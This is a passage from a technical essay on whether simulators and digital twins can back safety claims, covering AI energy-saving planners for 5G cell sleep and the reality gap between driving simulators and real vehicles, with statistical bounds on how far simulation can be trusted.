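Bouton and colleagues replace the hand-written model with several neural networks trained to predict the next hour's load and throughput from recent measurements and a proposed on/off action. The planner tries 100 action sequences, keeps the best 20%, generates new ones similar to those, and repeats this four times. It applies only the first action of the best sequence and plans again an hour later.

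The model estimates its uncertainty in two ways. Disagreement between the networks indicates a lack of training data, and each network can also predict a range of outcomes instead of a single value, to allow for noise. The planner simulates 40 possible futures for each sequence and adds a penalty wherever throughput falls below the floor. It can therefore choose a plan that is safe in nearly all the futures over one that only looks safe on average.

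This makes the planner more cautious, but it does not prove that the specification holds. In the simulation tests, the penalty was 1 for an hour awake and 10 for a violation. For a single hour considered alone, the planner lowers its expected penalty by letting the cell sleep whenever it estimates the chance of a violation at below about 10%. The actual chance could be higher if the model is wrong.

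The closed-loop tests ran in Ericsson's own simulator, which engineers had calibrated with data from a live network. It represented seven sites, 21 capacity cells and 2,000 users. For every version of a rival controller that had learned by trial and error in the same simulator, some version of the planner did better on both sleep and violations. In one example, a model without uncertainty estimates failed to predict a drop in throughput and caused two violations, while the model with them woke the cell in time. But the planner's model also learned from this simulator, so the tests could not reveal errors in the simulator.

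Bouton and colleagues could only test the planner on live data by replaying a week of records from a network of 150 sectors and working out what the planner would have done. They assumed that all of a sleeping cell's load would move to the coverage cell in the same sector, and counted how often the coverage cell's load would have reached 60%.

| Controller | Hours asleep per day | Share of readings with load of 60% or more |
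|---|---|---|
| Existing threshold rule | 4.5 | 0.4% |
| Planner ignoring noise, 50 Mbit/s floor | 18.4 | 1.9% |
| Planner ignoring noise, 60 Mbit/s floor | 13.4 | 1.1% |
| Planner allowing for noise, 50 Mbit/s floor | 16.0 | 2.2% |
| Planner allowing for noise, 60 Mbit/s floor | 11.0 | 1.5% |

The planner that allowed for noise put cells to sleep for less time and still overloaded the coverage cell more often, so the benefit seen in simulation did not reappear. The comparison is not quite fair, because the two planners used different network designs. The researchers had found that the design used in the planner that ignored noise barely responded to actions on live data. Given an input that switched a cell off, it predicted a load close to what the cell had carried while on. Such a model predicts almost no harm from sleep, which may explain some of that planner's 18.4 hours of sleep. Bouton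 and colleagues conclude that both the predictions and the constraints may need more work before a field deployment.

### Does the trust in planning tools carry over?

The path loss between a mast and a street doesn't depend on which cells are switched on. Drive tests made for planning are therefore still good evidence about coverage after a cell is switched off, provided they measured the cell that would take over and not only the strongest one.

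There is much less evidence about load and speed, because operators have mostly recorded their networks under cautious settings. According to Bouton and colleagues, live networks normally allow cells to sleep only between 1 and 7 a.m. Records from such a network contain almost no examples of a cell sleeping at noon. A planner that schedules 18.4 hours of sleep a day must place at least 12.4 of them outside that window, where nobody has checked the model's predictions. An optimising controller also tends to choose settings for which its model's predictions are too optimistic, because those settings appear to save the most.

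In *RAN-JEPA*, Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) try to work around the shortage of data on deliberate switching. They trained a model first on 30 million ordinary records from 264 base stations, then on 180 days of ordinary measurements from a laboratory network, and finally on 90 days of controlled switching in the laboratory to teach it the effects of actions. The laboratory had a real 5G base station with four cells, up to 500 emulated phones, and adjustable attenuators to imitate changes in path loss.

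For cells next to one that had gone to sleep, the new model's predictions were barely better than a simple forecast that repeats the last 15-minute average. Its error was 97% to 100% of the simple forecast's error, while a model with a design like Ericsson's did worse, at 115% to 122%. The simple forecast is useless for control because its prediction is the same whether or not the cell sleeps. The new model did best in the closed-loop tests, which compared only controllers that took the action into account. With about 5.5 percentage points of extra congestion time, it kept cells asleep 17.4% of the time, compared with 16.8% for the Ericsson-style model and 8.5% for a simple rule. Wu and colleagues don't claim that these differences are statistically significant.

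Average prediction error is therefore a poor guide to whether a model is suitable for choosing actions. Lu, Yan and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* about digital twins, which are simulators that engineers keep matched to a particular network. A twin can reproduce the real signal and traffic statistics and still give misleading evaluations of controllers, so engineers should test it on the control task itself.

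Tao and Xu (2025), in *Provable Performance Bounds for Digital Twin-driven Deep Reinforcement Learning in Wireless Networks*, propose a way to bound how well a controller trained in a twin will perform in the real network. Like the (1−e)^n bound, theirs is only as good as the estimate of how far the twin differs from the network. Here, that estimate has to cover settings that the network has hardly ever used. Ruah, Sifaou and colleagues (2025), in *How to Bridge the Sim-to-Real Gap in Digital Twin-Aided Telecommunication Networks*, review ways to calibrate the twin and to train controllers that allow for its remaining errors. These methods also need real measurements.

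Some designs already use the twin as the final check on settings. In *From RAN Control to Agentic Intelligence* (2026), only settings that the twin has "validated" reach the live network. Here, "validated" means that the settings passed a simulation, not that anyone compared the simulation with reality. The operator would in effect be accrediting the twin for every setting the controller might propose.

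### ARIA's radio network project

Net AI, a University of Edinburgh spin-out, has worked on this problem with ARIA's support. The university's Bayes Centre says the company built synthetic network datasets and realistic test environments to let engineers evaluate AI energy-saving decisions before applying them to live networks. Net AI also makes a forecasting engine that it deliberately biases against underestimating demand. A safety argument needs this kind of pessimism, but the engine applies it only to demand, not to where the phones go.

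The Bayes Centre reports that Net AI's tools typically cut a radio network's energy use by 10% to 35%, and by up to 60% at individual antennas in quieter areas. It attributes these savings to the company's products in general, not to the ARIA project. It mentions no proof that a controller meets a specification.

### Predicted and measured savings

To find out whether a simulator is good enough for this task, an operator would record its predictions of energy use and service, let the controller act on a live network, and compare the predictions with the measured results. Published trials tend to report either a prediction or a measurement, but not both.

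Telenor, a Norwegian operator, announced with Ericsson in March 2025 that an AI controller could reduce the energy use of radio units by up to 4% beyond existing measures, based on simulation. *How can AI ensure a smarter and more sustainable future for networks?*, on Telenor's research site, gives a predicted extra saving of 3% and 17% fewer breaches of a 20 Mbit/s minimum, and states that the work still needs real-world verification. *ONDT* (2026), which tests cell switching in a digital twin, reports a saving of about 35%, but throughput outages rose by 3 to 4 percentage points.

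Other companies have measured energy savings. Power use at Vodafone's test sites in London fell by up to 33% in a trial of Ericsson's software, according to Converge Digest. That figure is for the best site, not the average. The trial combined cell sleep with other features, including a deep-sleep mode for 5G radios that saves up to 70% of their energy, according to GSMA's *Ericsson - Vodafone UK, AI solutions for improved 5G energy efficiency*. China Mobile's *Towards AI-Native RAN* (2025) reports savings of 26.6% and 34.16% in a field trial, compared with using no energy-saving features. That baseline is easier to improve on than Telenor's, which already included the existing features.

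*Why AI-Powered RAN Is an Energy Efficiency Breakthrough*, an Ericsson article reposted by wallstreet-online, comes closest to comparing a simulator's predictions with field results. It reports that energy use at pilot sites fell by 10% to 12%, more than the target, while dropped calls and throughput stayed stable. But managers set the target as a goal, so beating it doesn't show that a simulator predicted the result.

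A proper comparison would be feasible. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one switch-off in 1,000 breaks the specification, an operator needs about 3,000 independent switch-offs without a failure. A network of 150 sectors with one switch-off each per day would produce that many in 20 days. Neighbouring sectors share traffic, so the results would not be fully independent and the trial would have to run longer. It would also have to include daytime switch-offs, perhaps starting with a few sectors where engineers could intervene.

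### What a wrong prediction costs

If a controller wrongly puts a capacity cell to sleep, downloads slow down until the base station's own software wakes the cell. A car that brakes too late has no comparable way to undo the mistake. The base station's software works like the run-time backup that Dalrymple and colleagues want for AI systems, and it doesn't depend on the controller's world model. Ericsson's simulator left out these rapid wake-ups, so it probably overestimated how long downloads would stay slow.

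However, the backup can fail to detect that someone needs a sleeping cell. It wakes a capacity cell when the coverage cell becomes busy, but a phone that cannot reach the coverage cell adds nothing to its load. If a basement or valley gets a signal only from the sleeping cell, a person there has no service, and their attempts to connect do not wake it. Usually this only delays a message, but someone who cannot call an ambulance could die. In many countries a phone can make emergency calls over another operator's network, but that helps only where another network has a signal.

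A bound on average throughput gives almost no protection against a single failed call, because one call barely changes the average. Emergencies can create unusual demand, such as when thousands of people call after an explosion, and a model trained on ordinary weeks has little basis for predicting it. If the same controller runs thousands of sites, it may make the same mistake at many of them at once.

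Operators can deal with emergency coverage separately from speed. They could allow a cell to sleep only if the cells that always stay on cover its whole area, with a generous margin. Wu and colleagues do something similar in the laboratory, where one cell always stays on and sleeping cells keep broadcasting the signal that phones use to find them. To check such a rule, engineers need to predict path loss but not traffic or the controller's choices, so existing planning tools and drive tests could supply most of the evidence. At the 99.9% reliability that emergency calls might need, engineers would still have to measure the weakest spots directly.

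## Driving simulators compared with real vehicles

A mobile network operator can check a coverage prediction by driving a van down the street and measuring the signal. It is harder to check a prediction that a self-driving car won't hit a pedestrian, because dangerous encounters are rare and nobody can stage them with real people. Developers therefore run many pedestrian tests in simulation, and researchers have repeated some of them with real vehicles to see whether the results agree.

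### What a driving simulator contains

At each step, a driving simulator calculates what the car's sensors would detect and passes this to the driving software, which returns steering, throttle and brake commands. The simulator then calculates where the car and everything around it will be a fraction of a second later. This is a closed-loop test because the software's actions change what it observes next. Replaying a recorded drive isn't a closed-loop test, because the recording stays the same whether or not the software brakes.

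*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) divides a driving test into six components, each of which can be real or simulated. The table lists each component and the kind of knowledge its simulated version is usually based on.

| Component | What it covers | Usual basis of the simulated version |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Road layout, weather, light | Maps, scans and photographs |
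| Actors | Other vehicles, cyclists, pedestrians | Hand-written rules or recorded traffic |
| Perception | Camera images, lidar and radar readings | Physics of light and radio, plus measured material properties |
| Localisation | The car's estimate of its own position | Models of positioning errors |
| Actuation | Steering, braking, throttle, vehicle motion | Mechanics, plus measured tyre behaviour |
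| Driving computer | The software and the hardware it runs on | The real software, often on a different computer |

Newton's laws describe how a car moves once the forces on it are known, but engineers get tyre grip from measurements. Light and radar waves also follow known laws, but to simulate a lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, engineers still need to know how much light a wet road or a dark coat reflects. No comparable laws describe how a cyclist will react to a car that hesitates.

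Even the well-understood parts of a driving simulator can give wrong results if engineers simplify them. Fast simulators often use the kinematic bicycle model, which treats the car as having one front wheel and one rear wheel that never slip sideways. The car then turns in a circle of radius L/tan δ, where L is the distance between the wheels and δ is the steering angle. With L = 2.8 metres and δ = 10 degrees, the radius is 15.9 metres at any speed. But at 15 m/s (54 km/h), staying on that circle needs a sideways acceleration of v²/R, or about 14 m/s², and ordinary tyres on a dry road manage perhaps 8 or 9. The real car would start to slide at a little over 40 km/h, but the simulated car would still pass a test of this turn at 54 km/h.

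Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Simulation-based Validation for Autonomous Driving Systems*, note that most industrial simulators run on video-game platforms. These platforms produce realistic scenes but don't supply all the information a safety check needs. For example, the open-source simulator LGSVL exports each car's position but not the type of junction it is approaching, so a program that checks right of way needs extra information.

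### What road miles can prove

For years the main argument for simulation was that nobody could drive far enough to prove a car safe. Human drivers in the US have about one fatal crash per 100 million miles. At a rate of r fatal crashes per mile, the chance of seeing none in m miles is e^(−rm), which falls to 5% when rm is about 3. A self-driving car would therefore need about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that it is no worse than human drivers. Lambertenghi and colleagues also put the requirement at hundreds of millions of kilometres. They add that a change to the software can require new evidence, and that road tests expose people to the failures the developer is looking for.

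Only a large commercial fleet can cover that kind of distance. Suppose one has driven 270 million miles without a human driver and had 144 injury crashes, while human drivers would have had 800 over the same distance. That is 82% fewer. A count of 144 can vary by about 24 either way by chance, so the true reduction would probably be between 79% and 85%.

Fatal crashes are too rare to measure with the same precision. Driving 270 million miles without one would only show that the rate was below about 1.1 per 100 million miles, which is no better than the human rate in the example. A company can also collect this many miles only after putting its cars on the road, so a developer that wants evidence before release, or for a new version or a new city, still needs another source.

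Simulated miles are much cheaper than real ones, but Li and colleagues reject large mileage totals as evidence of safety. Simulated miles are not all equally useful. For example, a billion miles on an empty simulated motorway would show very little about how a car behaves around pedestrians. A company also has to explain how its simulated miles relate to real ones.

### A test track and its digital copy

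An early comparison with a full-size car tested one carefully defined situation instead of accumulating mileage. For *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Fremont, Kim and colleagues used lidar scans and tens of thousands of photographs to build a digital copy of part of GoMentum Station, a test site in California. They loaded the copy into the LGSVL simulator and tested Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, both there and on the real track.

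In their scenario, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses, stops partway and hesitates. The researchers described it in Scenic, a programming language in which a short program defines a probability distribution over situations. They varied when the pedestrian set off (7 to 15 seconds after the car), how far the pedestrian walked before stopping (4 to 7 metres) and how long the pedestrian hesitated (1 to 3 seconds). The specification required the centre of the car to stay more than 2.5 metres from the centre of the pedestrian. The front bumper is 2.1 metres from the car's centre, so a pedestrian directly ahead could be centred just over 40 cm from the bumper without violating the specification.

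A program then drew 1,294 combinations at random and simulated each one. About 2% violated the specification, and these followed no simple pattern that a few hand-picked tests would have revealed. The researchers chose seven cases to repeat on the track: two that were unsafe in simulation, three that were safe but close to unsafe ones, and two that were safe with a wide margin. The track tests used a Lincoln MKZ and a pedestrian dummy pulled across the road by a motorised platform. Eight people needed half a day to set up and another half day for about 25 runs.

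| | Unsafe on the track | Safe on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe in simulation (8 runs) | 5 | 3 |
| Safe in simulation (15 runs) | 1 | 14 |

On the track, 62.5% of the runs of scenarios that had failed in simulation were unsafe, and 93.3% of the runs of scenarios that had passed were safe. In one unsafe run, the car braked, crept forward while the dummy stood still, and hit it. Apollo, the driving software, had failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. In four of the other five unsafe runs, the likely cause was that Apollo kept switching between giving way and going first.

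With so few runs, both percentages are very uncertain. The exact 95% confidence intervals are 24% to 91% for the first and 68% to 99.8% for the second. Even these ranges are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats 23 runs of seven cases as 23 independent tests.

The 93.3% matters more for a safety claim, because the other 6.7% of runs passed in simulation but were unsafe on the track. The 62.5% of simulated failures confirmed on the track shows that simulation is good at finding tests worth running, though the other three of the eight runs were false alarms that used up some track time. If both rates held for all 1,294 simulated cases, about 16 of the roughly 26 simulated failures would be unsafe on the track, as would about 85 of the 1,268 passes. The 85 is probably too high, because ten of the 15 runs behind that estimate used cases the researchers had chosen for being close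 to failure. All five runs of the two clearly safe cases were safe, but even with a failure rate of 45%, five runs in a row would all be safe 5% of the time.

To show the much stronger result that at most one simulated pass in 1,000 is wrong, the team would need about 3,000 runs without a failure, as with the cell switch-offs. At the team's pace, that would take a crew of eight 120 half days, and the result would apply only to one scenario at one junction.

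The simulated and real runs also differed more than the verdicts suggest. In one case, the simulated car's closest distance to the pedestrian was 4.8 metres, while the real car's ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres over five runs on the track. In the only false pass, the closest distance was 5.9 metres in simulation and 1.9 metres on the track.

Some of the difference between track and simulation came from the test equipment, because a person had to start the dummy by hand when a countdown ended. Fremont and colleagues therefore simulated four of the track runs five more times each, using the actual timings from the track. They measured the worst mismatch between two paths on a scale where one metre of distance counts the same as one second of delay. The average mismatch was 5 to 11 between track and simulation, compared with 1 to 4 among the repeated simulations. They concluded that the simulator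 was not yet accurate enough to support guarantees about the real car. Allowing for even the smallest average mismatch between track and simulation would raise the required distance in simulation from 2.5 metres to about 7.5, and none of the seven simulated cases kept the car even six metres away.

### When repeated simulations disagree

The five repeats of each run should have been identical, but they differed. LGSVL is deterministic, so the differences must have come from Apollo or its connection to the simulator. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) attributes similar variation to programs running in parallel, changes in how long a neural network takes to run, and communication delays. If one camera image arrives a few milliseconds late, the software brakes slightly later, which slightly changes the scene in later images.

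When the same simulated test is repeated, often only the car's path changes, but sometimes the verdict changes too. In *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022), between 1% and 5% of the simulated tests gave inconsistent verdicts, depending on the definition of failure. The researchers left these tests out of their dataset, which is reasonable for training a program to predict test results. But a safety assessor should want to see them, because the car is probably close to its limits in a test it sometimes fails.

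Inconsistent verdicts also undermine the exhaustive method that the Rome group used for the engine controller, because that method works only if the same inputs always produce the same result. If a scenario fails in one run out of 20, a single run will miss the failure 95% of the time, and engineers need 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. They could make the runs repeatable by forcing the simulator and the driving software to wait for each other at every step. But a real car's computer has variable delays too, so the repeatable simulation could miss failures that those delays cause.

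### When different simulators disagree

Changing the simulator affects the result more than repeating a run does. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) tested the same lane-keeping software on the same 70-metre road with three bends in three simulators. The car stayed in its lane in Udacity but left it in Donkey and BeamNG (*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*). *Two is Better Than One* (Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier study that found similar conflicts between two commercial simulators in tests of a pedestrian detection system.

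Sorokin and colleagues then used a search program to look for roads on which three lane-keeping networks would fail. They counted a failure as valid only if it recurred in all five repeats in each simulator the search had not used. On average, 47% of failures were valid when the search used one simulator, compared with 70% when it used two at once and favoured roads on which both agreed. Part of the improvement comes from an easier test, because failures found with one simulator had to recur in two others, while those found with a pair had to recur in only one.

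The best pair of simulators also depended on the driving network being tested. With BeamNG and Donkey, 99% of the failures were valid for one network but only 25% for another. The share for that second network was much higher with BeamNG and Udacity. An engineer with a new network would not know in advance which pair to choose.

Biagiola and colleagues call two such simulators "digital siblings" and report a failure only when both agree, to filter out errors peculiar to one simulator. The pair predicted failures better than either simulator alone, but those failures occurred in a third simulator, which represented a 1:16-scale car.

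Counting only the failures on which two simulators agree is a good way to find bugs, but it is a poor way to prove safety because it misses more real failures. Suppose each simulator raises a false alarm in 20% of safe scenarios and misses 20% of real failures, and their errors are independent. Requiring agreement reduces false alarms to 4% but raises missed failures to 36%. For a safety claim, engineers should instead count a scenario as a failure if it fails in either simulator. Missed failures then fall to 4%, but false alarms rise to 36% of safe scenarios.

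Real simulators don't make independent errors. Udacity and Donkey, for instance, run on the same game engine and both treat vehicles as rigid bodies. If neither models the spray from a lorry on a wet road, both will wrongly give the car a clear view. The companies that calibrated their 5G simulators against each other had the same problem, because they all used one channel model.

Two simulators can also agree on most scenarios while disagreeing about most failures. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) ran each of 592 scenarios in both a simple and a detailed simulator. The simple simulators gave the driving software the exact positions of other road users or simplified the car's motion. The pass or fail verdicts matched in 78.5% of scenarios for one driving system and 62.3% for the other, but nearly all the matches were passes. Both simulators reported a failure in only 1.7%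 of scenarios. By the paper's figures, the simple simulator reproduced at most about a quarter of the failures found in the detailed one.

The paper is inconsistent about which mismatch was more common. According to its text, the simple simulator mostly missed failures, but the percentages in a footnote imply that it raised false alarms more often. A separate check gives clearer evidence that missed failures are a serious problem. When Sorokin and colleagues took a sample of scenarios that had passed in the simple simulator and reran them in the detailed one, 20% failed in an emergency-braking test and 16% in a motorway test. The detailed simulator stood in for reality, so these figures don't include its own errors.

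### Where the mismatch comes from

Researchers can find out which part of a simulator causes wrong verdicts by replacing its parts with real ones step by step. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) did this in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, using a small model car on an indoor track. The car had a camera and a lidar-like depth sensor, but the "modalities" in the title are four ways of running a test, not types of sensor.

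One of the two driving systems tested was a neural network that steered directly from camera images and was trained on real drives in the same room. The other used the depth sensor to locate obstacles and planned a path around them. Both completed an easy course every time in all four set-ups. The table shows how many runs failed on a harder course, with one obstacle on a bend and another just after it.

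| Set-up | Camera system | Depth-sensor system |
|---|---|---|
| Everything simulated | 5 of 5 | 0 of 8 |
| Real car, simulated sensor data | 5 of 5 | 2 of 8 |
| Real car, virtual objects added to real sensor data | 0 of 5 | 4 of 8 |
| Everything real | 0 of 5 | 4 of 8 |

The same simulator produced false alarms for the camera driving system and missed real failures of the other system. In a different room, the error reversed for the camera system. The real car, with a background and floor that were new to it, failed all three runs, while the simulated car passed all three.

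The camera system's result is convincing despite the small numbers. If the real failure rates were equal, a split of five to none would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. For the depth-sensor system, a split as uneven as four to none in eight runs each would occur about 8% of the time.

A further test supports the view that the sensors were the cause. When Lambertenghi and colleagues gave the second system the true positions of the obstacles, it passed all eight runs in both simulation and reality. The typical mismatch between the simulated and real paths fell from 1.37 metres to 0.25 metres. The real sensor had detected the obstacles too late, and the simulated sensor had not reproduced this delay.

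The simulated steering was also badly wrong, but this mattered much less. At the same steering commands, the real car's turning radius was 1.79 metres to the left and 1.14 metres to the right, while the simulated car's was 0.98 metres in both directions. The driving software probably compensated, because it repeatedly compared the car's position with the planned path and corrected the difference. It could not compensate this way for an obstacle it hadn't detected. Engineers who judged the simulator by the size of its errors might therefore have spent their time improving the steering.

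Inserting virtual obstacles into real sensor data produced the same number of failures as real-world tests in every case. The method still needs a real car and a track, so it can't replace the thousands of cheap runs that make simulation attractive. It is also unclear how far the results apply to full-size cars, which are heavier, have suspension and drive much faster. Lambertenghi and colleagues expect similar problems with industrial simulators and full-size vehicles, though the problems may be larger or smaller.

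### What 235 studies measured

By 2026, researchers had published many studies on making driving simulators more realistic. In a mapping study, Lambertenghi and colleagues searched 4,195 publications from 2018 onwards and found 235 that measured or tried to reduce the reality gap. Of these, 56 only measured the gap and 179 (76%) tried to reduce it. Attempts to reduce it included using neural networks to make simulated images look more like photographs and connecting a real car to simulated traffic.

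The mapping study sorts the main measurements into four families: how closely the sensor data match, how similarly the driving software behaves, how accurately the vehicle moves, and what the safety outcomes are. Only 61 of the 235 studies report metrics from more than one family, including nine that cover at least three families and three that cover all four. Sensor comparisons are the most common, appearing in 107 studies. Safety outcomes such as collisions appear in 34. Only eight studies report how often the car passed or failed, or how often it had to hand over control.

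A study that measures only image quality can't show whether better images change any verdict, and they may not if the driving software already recognised the pedestrian. An image comparison also doesn't detect a delay of a tenth of a second, but a car at 15 m/s travels 1.5 metres in that time, which can turn a near miss into a collision. To find out whether an error changes the verdict, researchers have to trace it from the sensor data through the software's actions, as the model-car experiment did by supplying the true obstacle positions. A study can use several families of metrics without doing this, and Lambertenghi and colleagues could not determine from their data how many studies had done it.

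The literature therefore doesn't show how often a test passed in simulation is failed on the road. Lambertenghi and colleagues call for shared sets of paired simulated and real runs, with all four combinations of simulated and real verdicts reported, as in the table for the Californian test track. They also want routine scenarios kept separate from borderline ones, because a simulator can match reality in many easy cases and still be unreliable where the car barely stops in time.

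Car makers may already have better evidence than this. The mapping study covers only peer-reviewed publications in English and leaves out industrial reports, so its counts omit comparisons that companies have made with their own fleets. Outside researchers also can't easily check the published comparisons, because 188 of the 235 studies released no code, data or other test material.

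## Whether a driving simulator stays valid when the driving software changes

Every comparison between simulated and real runs uses one version of the driving software, and developers keep changing it. If engineers had to repeat the comparison after each update, simulators would save much less real-world testing than developers hope.

### Mobileye's argument

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, argue in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* that evidence that a simulator is valid does not carry over to new driving software. They think society will accept self-driving cars only if the death rate is about one per billion hours of driving, a thousandth of their rounded figure for human drivers. To demonstrate that rate on the road, a company would have to drive about 30 billion miles, and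 start again if it changed a single line of the planning code.

A simulator could supply those miles if its accident rate were accurate. Suppose the rate is accurate to within one accident per billion hours for one version of the driving software. The developers then release a new version that, once in 100 million hours, does something odd that confuses human drivers and leads to an accident. The simulator may well not include the drivers' reaction, since the old version never provoked it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that validating the simulator is as hard as validating the driving software itself.

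For example, suppose the old version has 2 accidents per billion hours and the simulator predicts 1.5. The new version is identical, except that once in 100 million hours it stops for no reason on a motorway slip road. The driver behind is looking over one shoulder for a gap in the traffic and runs into the car. The real rate is now 12 accidents per billion hours. But the simulated drivers never look away from the road ahead, so they always stop in time, and the simulator still predicts 1.5. A test fleet would have to drive about 300 million hours, or 9 billion miles at 30 miles per hour, for a 95% chance of having at least one such accident.

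### Comparing accident rates or comparing components

Matching real accident rates is not enough to show that a simulator will stay valid when the driving software changes. *Conformance Testing for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (Qin, Hashemi and colleagues, 2023) makes the related point that a model and a real system can meet a specification equally often while behaving completely differently. If a simulator's brakes are too strong and its camera detects pedestrians too late, the two errors might cancel out and give the right accident rate for one version of the software, but they would no longer cancel out if the next version relied more on lidar.

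Engineers can check each component of the simulator against its own measurements, but Mobileye's conclusion also assumes that they have only accident rates to compare. A tyre has the same grip on a wet road whichever program applies the brakes, so grip measurements stay useful after an update as long as the new version doesn't brake or steer outside the measured range. In the slip-road example, every component was right except the model of the driver behind.

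An engineer who knew about the unexplained stops could test that model without waiting for accidents. A few dozen volunteers in a mock-up car would probably be enough to show that people looking for a gap often hit a car that stops in front of them. Discovering that the new version makes these stops is harder. It could take hundreds of millions of simulated hours, and it works only if the simulator reproduces whatever triggers the stop.

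Checking components helps much less when the action is common and the dangerous reaction to it is rare. If the new version hesitated at every junction and one driver in a billion responded by pulling out in front of it, a test with a few dozen volunteers would almost certainly miss it.

The model of other drivers is also the component with the weakest evidence. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) defend simulation in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, where their method produces rare dangerous events 2 to 20 times as often as ordinary random sampling. They trained their simulated drivers on recordings of US highway traffic, but acknowledge that such recordings give no insight into how automated cars and people interact. They also warn that faults in complex systems often arise where components meet, so testing components separately is not enough.

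### Combining components that engineers checked separately

*Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lützow, Urbano and colleagues, 2026) shows when checking each component separately is enough to check the whole system. Its models predict a range of values at each moment instead of a single value. The paper proves that if each component's range always contains what the real component does, the combined model's range contains what the real system does. This holds for components in series, side by side or in a feedback loop, so it could in principle apply to a driving simulator.

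Measurements can only statistically support the claim that a run always stays inside the range. If engineers fit k parameters to m test runs, the expected probability that a new run stays inside the range is at least 1 − k/(m+1). This bound requires the new run to be exchangeable with the test runs, which roughly means that it comes from the same mix of conditions.

Lützow and colleagues tried the method on a car brake. They fitted six error bounds to six test runs, for which the formula guarantees only a 1/7 (14%) chance that the model will contain a new run. The model did contain two runs that were not used to fit it, but a 99.9% guarantee would take 5,999 runs. All eight runs used the same braking command, so the evidence would not cover driving software that pumps the brakes or presses them lightly. The researchers say that a practical guarantee would need varied commands and many more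 tests.

They also doubled a setting in the software that controls brake pressure. The pressure then rose faster, and between 0.2 and 0.4 seconds into the test some of it fell outside the range the old model had predicted. To cover the new run, they had to widen one of the error bounds from 0.27 to 0.73. Before measurements of the changed software exist, engineers can only widen the range by judgement, without a statistical guarantee.

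That controller is part of the brake unit, so the update changed the component itself. An update to the software that decides when to brake would change only the commands the brake receives. Engineers could prepare for this by testing the brake with a much wider variety of commands than the current software sends. They cannot do the same for human drivers, because nobody can list everything that future software might do in front of them.

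### Using the measured error as a safety margin

Engineers can also allow for the simulator's error. Suppose the real car is never more than d metres from where the simulated car is at the same moment. If a proof shows that the simulated car stays at least c metres from a pedestrian, the real car stays at least c − d metres away. If the real pedestrian can also be up to p metres from the simulated one, the guaranteed clearance falls to c − d − p. With c = 3, d = 0.8 and p = 1, it is 1.2 metres. On the Californian test track, the mismatch was so large that none of the simulated cases counted as safe with such a margin.

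Conformance testing is one way to look for d. *Conformance Testing as Falsification for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Abbas, Hoxha and colleagues, 2014) describes a method that starts a model and its implementation in the same conditions, gives both the same inputs, and searches for inputs that make their outputs diverge. Two outputs count as close if every value in one has a similar value in the other at nearly the same time. To turn this into a clearance, engineers have to add the distance the car covers during the permitted time difference, which at 20 m/s is 2 metres for every tenth of a second.

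The search can prove that the model is inaccurate for a particular input by finding a large divergence there, but it can't rule out inaccuracy for inputs nobody tried, as *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) acknowledges.

Qin and colleagues therefore express conformance as a probability. Suppose the real and simulated paths differ by less than 0.8 metres in at least 99% of runs, and the simulated car clears the pedestrian by more than 0.8 metres in 99.9% of runs. The real car then avoids the pedestrian in at least 98.9% of runs, because even if the two kinds of failure always occur in different runs, they affect at most 1.1% of runs in total.

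One definition of a valid simulator covers inputs that follow a known distribution, and a stricter one takes the worst case over all possible inputs. A new version of the driving software sends different commands to the car, so a bound on the simulator's error under the old distribution no longer applies. A bound for all possible commands would still apply, but it is far harder to establish.

Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026) explain in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* that how closely the model has to match also depends on the specification. A proof that a car never enters a certain area only requires the car's real position to be inside the predicted range at each moment. A rule about the order of events, such as waiting after giving way until the crossing is clear, requires a model that can reproduce the whole sequence.

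### What 300 paired runs can show

Engineers can bound the gap between simulation and reality without assuming how the errors are distributed. They make N independent pairs of real and simulated runs, record the largest distance between the two paths in each pair, and use the largest of these N gaps as the bound. Let g be the gap that a share ε of all such pairs would exceed. The largest recorded gap is smaller than g only if all N gaps are, which has probability (1−ε)^N.

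With N = 300 and ε = 0.01, this probability is 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. So the engineers can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of further runs will have a larger gap than any they have seen.

In *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022) applied this calculation to single steps of movement. They sent a robot to a random position, gave it a random command, and compared the result with a simple model's prediction. For small wheeled robots, they used 600 comparisons to calculate a gap that at most 0.5% of further steps should exceed, and a larger set of 2,400 comparisons was consistent with this. For a four-legged robot, they used 100 comparisons to calculate a gap that at most 3% of further steps should exceed. Both bounds have 95% confidence.

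The researchers then added random errors of up to the measured size to their simulation and chose controllers that stayed safe in it. In further hardware tests, all 40 runs of the wheeled robots and all 10 runs of the four-legged robot succeeded. This is encouraging, but 40 successes show only that the failure rate is below about 7%, with 95% confidence.

The bound also covers only one step at a time. With an error rate of 0.5% per step, the guaranteed probability of completing 200 steps without an error is only 37% (0.995^200, from the formula (1−e)^n). Even that assumes the rate holds in the states the controller steers the robot into, but it was measured in randomly drawn states.

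The same problem arises with whole runs when the driving software changes. Suppose the old version brakes hard in one run out of 1,000, and in those runs the simulator is wrong by 3 metres. A set of 300 paired runs has a 74% chance of including no hard braking, in which case the largest recorded gap might be 0.8 metres. That bound is correct for the old version. But if the new version brakes hard in one run out of five, the gap will exceed 0.8 metres in at least 20% of runs. The calculation requires all runs to come from the same distribution, and the update has changed that distribution.

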